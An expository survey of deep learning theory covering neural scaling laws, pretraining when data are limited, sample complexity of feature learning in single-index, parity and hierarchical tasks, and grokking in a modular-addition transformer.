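*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refits the published losses of Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, and reports an irreducible loss of about 1.82 nats and a data exponent of 0.37. If we ignore the separate term for model size and extrapolate the fitted formula, getting within 0.1 nats of the irreducible loss takes about 620 billion tokens, getting within 0.05 takes 4.1 trillion, and getting within 0.01 takes 330 trillion.

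The estimated exponent is sensitive to the fitting method. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving *E* out of the formula can make the estimate less than half the proper value.

### The curse of dimensionality

Simple geometry suggests that the exponent should be tiny. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with *d* dimensions, and all we know about the target function is that it changes no faster than some fixed rate. A prediction for a new input then has to rely on nearby training examples. Halving the distance to the nearest example takes 2^*d* times as many examples, because a grid with half the spacing has 2^*d* times as many points. The error therefore falls as *n*^(−1/*d*).

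Halving the error takes four times the data in two dimensions and about a thousand times in ten. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, which have 2,352 pixel values, the factor has 709 digits. Smoother functions need less data. If the first *s* derivatives are bounded, the exponent rises to *s*/*d*, but this helps little when *d* is in the thousands.

Image classifiers need less data, so real tasks must have helpful structure. One candidate is low intrinsic dimension. Photographs of a single object that differ only in the camera's distance and two viewing angles lie on a three-dimensional surface, however many pixels they have. For these photographs, the same argument gives an exponent of 1/3.

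Error can also fall faster if the kernel's spectrum suits the target. With *n* noise-free examples, a kernel method learns roughly the *n* strongest directions of its kernel, and its error is the part of the target that lies in the remaining directions. If the *i*-th direction holds a share of the target proportional to *i*^(−1.5), the error falls roughly as *n*^(−0.5), whatever the number of input dimensions. Learning is slow if most of the target lies in weak directions.

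This theory covers lazy networks, whose features stay fixed, but language models learn their features. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem in deep learning theory.

### Deriving the exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text collection. They reason that earlier words help predict the next one, but a network can learn to use a distant word only with enough training data to reveal that words so far apart are related.

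Take two tokens *n* positions apart. For every pair of vocabulary items, we can compare how often the pair occurs at that distance with how often it would occur if the two positions were independent. These differences form a large matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance *n*. In real text it falls roughly as *n*^(−β). In a sample of *P* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√*P*. A true correlation stands out from this noise only up to a distance of about

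*n** ∝ *P*^(1/(2β)),

which is the usable context.

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Let *H*ₙ be the uncertainty (conditional entropy) about the next token given the previous *n* tokens. It approaches its limit *H*∞ roughly as

*H*ₙ − *H*∞ ∝ *n*^(−γ).

If the network predicts as well as anyone could from its usable context and ignores everything earlier, its excess loss is *H*ₙ − *H*∞ at *n* = *n**. Substituting the formula for *n** gives

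excess loss ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)),

so the scaling exponent is γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They counted token pairs to get β. Counting does not work for γ because long contexts almost never repeat, so they estimated γ from how the loss of their best-trained models fell with context length. Most of the models were GPT-2-style transformers with 98 million parameters. For WikiText they also trained versions with 274 million and 600 million parameters, to check that model size was not limiting the loss. The fitted exponents below come from the first eight points of each learning curve.

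| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, 95% interval | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, then, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the excess loss by about 20%.

A stricter test uses the separate loss curve for each context length *n*. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by *n*^γ and dividing the amount of data by *n*^(2β) should make the curves coincide. They did for the GPT-2-style models on both collections. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with β near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

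The derivation assumes that learning within the usable context is fast. If the network's errors there fall as *P*^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so the formula holds only if δ is larger. In measurements on TinyStories with context lengths up to 12, δ was always larger. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context grows.

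The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants, but the range tested is narrow. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept 100,000 or more. The WikiText value of γ was estimated from only three points. The fits are straight lines on logarithmic axes, which assumes that the irreducible loss is zero. Because this assumption applies to both γ and the observed exponent, the match between prediction and observation is still meaningful. But the exponents might be larger if the irreducible loss were fitted, so they aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's 0.37.

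### Other explanations of the exponent

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills, the most common first. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to *k*^(−*a*), with *a* above 1, and that learning any skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples. With *D* tokens, the network learns about the first *D*^(1/*a*) skills. The loss from the rest is then proportional to *D*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*), which gives an exponent of 0.25 if *a* = 4/3. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a related law for a toy language model from the skewed frequencies of words, and its curves closely match results on real text. However, this law describes how loss falls with the model's width rather than with data.

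The same is true of the explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small model to compress and reconstruct lists of features. When the model represented nearly all the features with overlaps, its loss fell as 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlap between many vectors packed into *m* dimensions is about 1/*m*. In four families of real language models, the loss fell as width^(−0.91). Liu, Liu and Gore did not study how the loss depends on data, so superposition does not yet provide an alternative to γ/(2β).

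In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that the data exponent is always close to 1/3 and that the text affects only the coefficient *B*. In their account, the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of how the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, shrinks the gradients as predictions become confident. When every step uses fresh text, data and training time grow together, so the same exponent applies to both. The two published estimates for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3.

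In the most useful experiment for separating these accounts, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 nodes. They built the graph so that neither the nodes' frequencies nor the transitions between them follow a power law. The excess loss still fell as *D*^(−0.75), and a power law fitted the curves about 24 times better than an exponential. Power-law learning therefore does not require skewed frequencies. It does not require a smooth, low-dimensional surface either, since, as they point out, sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

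They then used text of increasing complexity, from the output of a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before, to real web text. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. In bigram text, tokens before the previous one add no information about the next, so a longer usable context cannot lower the loss, and something other than Cagnetta and colleagues' mechanism must produce the power law. That mechanism may still dominate in natural text, where longer contexts do help.

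The evidence against a single universal exponent is that the fitted intervals for TinyStories and WikiText do not overlap. Liu and Gore suggest that such data-dependent exponents describe early training, when predictions are still vague, and that the steeper law holds later. This is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training large models on several collections with very different values of γ/(2β), fitting the irreducible loss each time, and checking whether the exponents differ.

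### Training when the data run out

The supply of good text grows much more slowly than computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on fresh text. After that, the benefit of more passes fell quickly.

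With too many passes, the loss on new text actually rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe this by adding a penalty to the power law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

(number of extra passes) × (parameters / unique tokens).

Larger models therefore overfit sooner, but they also start from a lower loss. With 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation, a model with 2.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.88 nats after three passes, while one with 700 million parameters reached 3.02 after ten. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, and raising it to ten times its usual value cut the penalty by about 70%.

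Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far one can get with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With this setting tuned, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting. They also trained ensembles, which are sets of models that differ only in their random seeds and whose predictions are averaged. By extrapolating to infinitely large models and ensembles, they estimated the best possible losses:

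| Recipe | Best loss | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

A real ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data, so the gain does not depend entirely on extrapolation. The final model does not have to be large either. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million parameters partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

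A repeat of the analysis with up to 1.6 billion tokens found data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and irreducible losses of 1.89 to 1.96 for all three recipes. Better training therefore seems to lower the coefficient *B* without changing the exponent. With an exponent this small, a fivefold gain in data efficiency reduces the excess loss by only about a third.

Later work found that many more passes over the data can be useful. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens. With large batches, the lowest loss was 3.12, after 8 passes. With smaller batches, whose noisier gradients probably discourage overfitting, it was 2.98, after 20 passes. Regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing the layers that read and write tokens lowered it to 2.95, after 32 passes. A model with a tenth of the parameters benefited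 from 240 passes. But small batches require many sequential steps, and Min estimates that the same approach could take over 20 years for a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion unique tokens.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained their models to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. This improved models that already used strong weight decay about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data would have. They found that most of the reported advantage of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, on repeated data came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models they were compared with.

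Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *q0*. They saved many versions of a model during training, trained each one partly to imitate the one before, and combined their predictions with learned weights. With 100 million tokens and 960 passes in total, this method did as well as a public baseline would with about 12.9 times as much data. An ordinary ensemble of eight models already gave a gain of about 10 times, so most of the improvement came from ensembling and strong regularisation.

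Another approach is to spend more computation on each token without adding parameters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) does this by running the same layers repeatedly. It reports better results with 10 to 100 million words, where enlarging a standard transformer often made results worse. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) finds that a related method beats extra passes when there are more than about 75 unique tokens per parameter.

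Liu and Gore's theory implies that once the data are plentiful and varied enough, training is limited by the number of steps rather than by unique data. A dataset of 200 million tokens clearly doesn't meet that condition, since even with unlimited computation, Kim and colleagues' best estimate is more than 1.2 nats above the irreducible loss. Nobody has run the same test with trillions of tokens.

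### What a smooth average hides

The loss averages over many different predictions, so its curve can be smooth even if each part of the task improves abruptly. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, each context distance has its own data threshold, and the total loss falls steadily because the thresholds are spread out. Learning skills in order of frequency has the same effect.

A feature may also be too rare for learning it to noticeably change the average loss. If a feature matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, the average loss falls by 0.0002 nats. Kim and colleagues' estimates of the best loss varied by up to 0.02 between random seeds, a hundred times as much.

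The average loss can even fall while the loss on many individual tokens rises. In Xu and colleagues' largest model, hiding some of the input tokens during training lowered the average loss by only 0.03, but the loss fell by at least 1 nat on 6.61% of the test tokens and rose by at least 1 nat on 5.41%.

Even the exact shape of a scaling curve may not show which features a network has. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the loss falls as 1/width if the network represents nearly all features, including rare ones, with some overlap that blurs them. It also falls as 1/width if the network represents only the most common features and leaves out the rest, provided that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*².

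## How many examples it takes to find the relevant features

Nobody knows in advance which features of natural data a network needs. Theorists therefore study artificial tasks where they choose the relevant features themselves, so they can check how many examples a network needs to find them.

In a single-index task, the input **x** has *d* independent Gaussian coordinates, but the target depends on only one hidden direction **u**, a vector of length 1:

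*y* = *g*(**u** · **x**).

In a multi-index task, the target depends on a fixed number of hidden directions, which stays small as the input dimension *d* grows. A neuron has begun to learn a hidden direction when the correlation between its weights and that direction (the cosine of the angle between them) is clearly above zero. With random initial weights, the correlation is only about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions.

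### Leaving the random start

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied online training, which uses a fresh example for every step. In their setting the average loss depends only on the correlation *m* between the weights and **u**. Near *m* = 0 it has the form

constant − *c* · *m*^*k*,

and the power *k* is called the information exponent.

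The slope of this curve is proportional to *m*^(*k*−1), so at a random start the pull towards **u** is only about *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Averaging over *n* examples reduces the noise in that direction to about 1/√*n*. The pull therefore stands out from the noise once *n* reaches about *d*^(*k*−1). Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this is the right number for *k* of 3 or more, apart from logarithmic factors. For *k* = 1 the number is about *d*, and for *k* = 2 about *d* log *d*. The table leaves out constants and assumes 1,000 dimensions and a neuron that applies the same *g* as the target:

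| Information exponent | Example of a target, with *z* = **u** · **x** | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | 1,000 |
| 2 | *z*² | 7,000 |
| 3 | *z*³ − 3*z* | 1 million |
| 4 | *z*⁴ − 6*z*² + 3 | 1 billion |

The target *z*³ on its own has exponent 1 because it tends to be large when *z* is large. Subtracting 3*z* removes this correlation and makes the task about a thousand times harder.

Ben Arous and colleagues show that once the correlation has reached a fixed size, about *d* further examples are enough to bring it close to 1. When the exponent is 3, the initial search therefore uses nearly all the data.

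### Parity and the leap

Suppose the input is *d* independent bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of four of them, *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄. This is a parity task. Knowing three of the four bits doesn't help predict the label, so a network's predictions don't improve until it finds all four.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare parity with a "staircase":

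*z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄.

The staircase contains the same four-bit product as the parity, but *z*₁ is correlated with the label on its own. Once the network has found *z*₁, the second term makes *z*₂ easy to find, and each later term does the same for the next bit. A function's leap measures this difference. When the function is written as a sum of such products, ordered to introduce new bits as gradually as possible, the leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity.

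They conjecture that online training needs about *d*^(*k*−1) steps for a leap *k* of 2 or more, and about *d* steps for a leap of 1. With 100 bits, that means about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the parity, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A kernel method, such as a lazy network, would need roughly *d*⁴ = 100 million examples for either, because the number of examples it needs depends only on the size of the largest product.

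Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. They also used ordinary online training to teach a network a function of 100 bits whose four terms are products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error fell in steps, with long plateaus before the network learned the next four or five bits. The last term alone would have a leap of 14, but the earlier terms reduce the leap of the whole function to 5.

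### What the data determine and what training can find

A four-bit parity is hard to learn even though very few examples are enough to identify it. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four bits out of 100, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 30 examples, the right choice is almost certainly the only one left. But finding it this way means checking millions of combinations, and the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of *d* grows as *d*^*k*.

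The statistical limit is the number of examples needed to determine the answer. The computational limit is the number an algorithm needs if it must also finish in a reasonable time, usually taken to mean a time that grows as a fixed power of *d*. This limit depends on which algorithms we allow. If all the labels are correct, learning a parity means solving a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination does quickly from about *d* examples. Gradient descent instead relies on correlations, which are almost absent in a parity.

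Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, worked out how many examples it takes to find the relevant directions in multi-index tasks with Gaussian inputs. An exhaustive search over directions needs about *d* examples. Efficient algorithms need about *d*^(*k**/2), and never fewer than about *d*, where *k** is the generative leap exponent. They give an algorithm that needs only this many, and they prove that no method based on low-degree polynomials of the data can do better.

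*k** can be smaller than the information exponent because an algorithm can transform the labels first. The target *z*⁴ − 6*z*² + 3 has no correlation with *z*², but it exceeds 3 only when *z* is above 2.45 or below −2.45. If we replace each label with 1 when it exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, the new label is correlated with *z*², so *k** is 2 and about *d* examples are enough. Damian and colleagues show that *k** is at most 2 for piecewise linear functions, and the same holds for polynomials.

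The trick fails for a Gaussian version of parity, where the label is the sign of a product of *r* hidden coordinates. The label has only two values, so the trick can't extract any more information from it, and *k** = *r*. With *r* = 6, algorithms of this kind need about *d*³ examples, although about *d* examples are enough to determine the answer.

### Finding several directions with about *d* examples

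Ordinary training can reuse examples, so the information exponent does not necessarily limit it. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of multi-index polynomials from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than *d*. Earlier guarantees for networks required about *d*² examples, or *d* raised to the power of the leap.

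Their network starts with tiny weights, so its output stays near zero and the neurons hardly affect one another. With suitable settings, each gradient step then multiplies a neuron's weights by the same matrix, apart from a constant:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓᵢ **x**ᵢ**x**ᵢᵀ,

where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss for example *i* when the output is zero. This matrix stretches the hidden directions by factors between 1/κ and 1, and it stretches all other directions by about √(*d*/*n*) because of noise. Repeating the step therefore strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise. For *T* steps to suppress the noise, *n* must be at least about κ²*d*^(1+1/*T*), which grows as *d*² for one step, *d*^1.5 for two and *d*^1.25 for four.

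Too many steps, however, turn every neuron towards the strongest hidden direction, and the network loses the others. The best compromise is to stop after about √(log *d*/log κ) steps, which gives

*n* ≈ κ²(log *d*)² · *d*^(1 + 2√(log κ/log *d*)),

up to a constant. The exponent of *d* approaches 1 slowly. For κ = 2, it is 1.63 at a thousand dimensions and still 1.45 at a million.

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, and a target that is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions. It also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other on separate data. The most restrictive assumption is that the matrix reveals all the hidden directions at once, which excludes targets where the network can detect some directions only after finding others.

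The loss also affects whether the matrix reveals the hidden directions. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on the sum of two fourth-degree targets like the one in the table, in 200 to 500 dimensions. With squared loss, no neuron aligned with a hidden direction even at 80 examples per dimension. With the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, the best neuron aligned almost perfectly above about 20 examples per dimension. By limiting the influence of large labels, the Huber loss transforms them much as the threshold at 3 does. In another of their simulations, with a simple quadratic target, the number of examples needed was *d*^α, with α falling towards 1 as *d* increased. This agrees with the theorem, although they trained both layers together with a standard optimiser.

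Even when the number of examples needed is proportional to *d*, the constant can be large. For the target *z*², the best efficient algorithms begin to find the hidden direction at 0.5 examples per dimension, but in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) found that a one-neuron network with a random start needed about 6. Starting from a good initial guess, computed from the data by another method, reduced this about fivefold. Montanari and Wang predicted the figure of 6 from the curvature of the loss, which slopes down towards the hidden direction only if there are enough examples. They proved how many examples it takes for this slope to appear early in training, but their claim that the slope decides whether the network eventually finds the direction rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

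### Data built from nested rules

Two-layer networks can handle all these tasks, so the tasks cannot explain why depth helps. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduces the random hierarchy model to study that question. Each class label can be written as any of *m* different strings of *s* high-level symbols. Each of those symbols can be written as any of *m* different strings of *s* lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels. The network sees only the bottom level, which has *d* = *s*^*L* symbols, and must recover the class. The rules are random, except that no string can come from two different symbols. Strings that come from the same symbol are called synonyms.

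Deep networks learned the task from about *n*_c · *m*^*L* examples, where *n*_c is the number of classes. Two-layer networks needed a substantial share of all the inputs that the rules can produce. The table shows what this means for eight classes, eight symbols per level, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2:

| Levels | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
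| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

The experiments with two-layer networks covered only two levels, since the numbers soon become impossible.

A counting argument explains the deep network's figure. Suppose we count how often each pair of neighbouring bottom-level symbols appears in each class. Synonymous pairs have the same true frequencies, because they come from the same higher-level symbol, while other pairs usually have different ones. With three levels, these frequencies typically differ from their average by about 35%. With 4,096 examples, each pair appears about eight times per class, so chance also shifts the counts by about 1/√8, or 35%. With many fewer examples, chance hides the differences and nobody could tell which pairs are synonyms.

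Cagnetta and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned the synonyms. They swapped strings for their synonyms and measured how far the representation moved, as a fraction of the distance between two unrelated inputs. This fraction dropped from near 1 to near 0 at about the number of examples where the test error fell. Swaps at the lowest level barely changed the second layer's representation, swaps one level higher barely changed the third layer's, and so on. When *s* = 2, learning each level of rules in effect halves the length of the input.

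Depth alone was not enough. Deep networks in the lazy regime failed even when their architecture matched the rules. Deep networks that learn features also failed when the rules were arranged so that no low-level string was more common in one class than in another. This version of the task generalises parity, and the networks did little better than guessing even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs.

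*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi et al., 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly *m*^*L* examples. The grouping of symbols is built into the network's architecture, and the layers are trained one at a time, each to predict the label from a single group. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more data. The proof also shows that each layer learns to map a string to the probabilities of the class labels given that string, which are the same for synonyms. The layers do not recover the hidden symbols, which is impossible in general without seeing them.

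Variants of the model change how much data is needed but keep the same pattern. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) adds *s*₀ uninformative symbols for every informative one. For networks with separate filters at each position, this multiplies the data needed by (*s*₀ + 1)^*L*, which is eight for *s*₀ = 1 and three levels. The networks learn to ignore small shifts of the symbols at the same point as they learn the synonyms. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, on a two-level version. They needed about *m*^(*L*+1) examples to produce strings that mostly obeyed the rules.

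### Estimating the cost without following training

Exact results of this kind are hard to obtain for each new architecture. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, propose a shortcut based on the probability *p* that a network with random weights already resembles the target. They show that the number of examples must be at least proportional to log(1/*p*). In Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, the same logarithm gives a sufficient number of examples.

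To estimate log(1/*p*), Rubin and colleagues list ways the neurons could produce the target and look for the most probable one. Take a three-layer network with *d* = 100 inputs and 10,000 units in its second layer, and the target *z*³ − 3*z*. If no neuron learns a feature, the estimate is about *d*³, or a million. If *M* units in the second layer each learn the hidden direction, it is about 100*M* + 10,000/*M*. The first term measures how improbable the specialised units are, and the second falls as more of them contribute to the output. The sum is smallest at *M* = 10, where it is about 2,000.

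If the widths grow in proportion to *d*, the method predicts that the network needs about *d* examples. For an attention layer with a cubic target, it predicts that a text four times as long requires twice as many examples. Experiments agreed with both predictions. But the method gives only growth rates, and several of its steps are heuristic. It also describes networks after very long training with noise and doesn't count the time spent searching, so its estimate for *z*³ − 3*z* can be about *d* when online training needs about *d*².

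### Inputs that repeat the same information

The Gaussian and parity tasks have independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies inputs that contain many noisy copies of a few hidden bits. Suppose there are 300 input bits in three groups of 100. Each group copies one hidden bit, with 20% of the copies flipped, and the label is the parity of the three hidden bits. A majority vote within each group would recover the hidden bits almost perfectly.

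Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that if the copies are reliable enough, a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden bits from a number of examples that grows only as (log *d*)². In their simulations of the three-bit parity, the number of examples needed hardly changed with *d* once *d* was large enough. With independent inputs, a three-bit parity would take about *d*² examples, or 90,000 for 300 bits. However, the network in the proof needs about 2^*N* neurons for *N* hidden bits.

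In another experiment, a network was trained to recognise three types of cell from the activity of their genes. Adding genes beyond the 200 most variable barely changed how accuracy improved with the number of examples. This fits the theory, but it is a weak test because the three types are easy to tell apart.

### A short rule that training misses

The Möbius function μ(*n*) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides *n*. Otherwise it is +1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A program of a few lines can compute μ(*n*) by factoring *n*, so the function has a very short description. *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) nevertheless proves that a standard way of training networks fails to learn it.

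The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and width that receive either the digits of *n* in a prime base or its remainders after division by many primes. Training uses gradient descent with added noise, and the number of steps and the precision can grow no faster than a power of the input size *d*. Under these conditions, the chance that the trained network beats the constant prediction 0 by even a small margin shrinks faster than any power of *d*. For binary digits, this is because μ has almost no correlation with any parity of the digits, so the gradient contains almost no information about μ. Pozdnyakov proves similar limits for kernel methods.

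The result relies on a symmetry in training, which must work equally well if the encoded inputs are rotated in certain ways. The theorem doesn't cover a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits, though Pozdnyakov expects such a transformer to fail too. In experiments by Lowry-Duda that the paper cites, transformers learned something about which numbers have square factors but did little or no better than guessing at predicting μ itself.

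### How far the estimates apply to natural data

The exponents in these theorems are hard to apply to natural data, because calculating a leap requires knowing the target function and it is unclear which *d* to use. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixel values, vary in only about 15 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072, vary in about 50. The theorems for independent inputs may therefore greatly overestimate the data needed for images.

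Cagnetta and colleagues roughly estimate how many examples CIFAR-10 requires. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, *n*_c · *m*^*L* lies between about 1,000 and 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs. A fourth level would raise the upper figure to about 500,000, ten times the size of the training set, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

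The counting argument behind the formula has been easier to apply to real language than the formula itself. The 2026 derivation of scaling exponents for language applies the argument to correlations measured in actual text instead of assuming a set of rules.

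## When networks stop memorising and learn a rule

Whether a network finds a rule depends on how long it trains as well as on the number of training examples. On some tasks, a network first memorises its training examples and gets almost every new example wrong. Then, after many more passes through the same data, its accuracy on new examples climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed generalisation in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, and called it grokking.

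### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network computes its answers. The task is addition modulo 113. Given two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 112, the network must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830), using strong weight decay. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

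The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *n* by the cosine and sine of the angle *w*ₖ*n*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. It then does three things:

1. It looks up the cosines and sines for *a* and *b*.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
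3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score that is a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over several frequencies.

Adding 113 to a number adds a whole number of full turns to each angle, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 give the same angles. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

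Nanda and colleagues tested this description by changing the network. When they kept only the parts of the scores at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that carry the result from the hidden units to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing (4.73). The evidence for the description is unusually strong, partly because the task has so few inputs that they could check all of them.

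### Tracking the rule during training

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on them earlier in training. They calculated a restricted loss, with only these frequencies kept in the scores, and an excluded loss, on the training data with these frequencies removed. The excluded loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

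| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that does a particular job. The addition circuit formed gradually and was in place before test accuracy jumped. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on new pairs. A network with a poor test score may therefore still have learned a rule.

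These measures work only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when the jump would happen, and the measures apply only to this kind of task.

### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

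Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network switches from memorising to following a rule because the rule-following circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Even after the network has fitted every training example, larger weights still raise its scores and so lower its prediction loss, but weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights. Training with weight decay therefore gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the less efficient one. On this account, grokking requires the rule-following circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

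The squared weight size a network needs to use the rule does not depend on the number of training examples, but the size it needs to memorise them grows with each additional example. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule needs a squared weight size of 1,500 to reach a certain score, and that memorising needs 1 per example. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 1,000, which is less than the rule needs, but with 3,000 examples it needs twice as much as the rule. The two are equal at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this case.

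Varma and colleagues measured separately how large the weights must be for memorising and for the trigonometric algorithm. They trained some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on so many pairs that almost all of the score came from the trigonometric algorithm. For a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data set grew, but the other networks did not.

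The theory also predicted a new effect, called ungrokking. A network first trained on all the pairs then continued training on a small subset of them. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the subset contained no new or contradictory examples. As predicted, this threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, since the strength does not change which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs.

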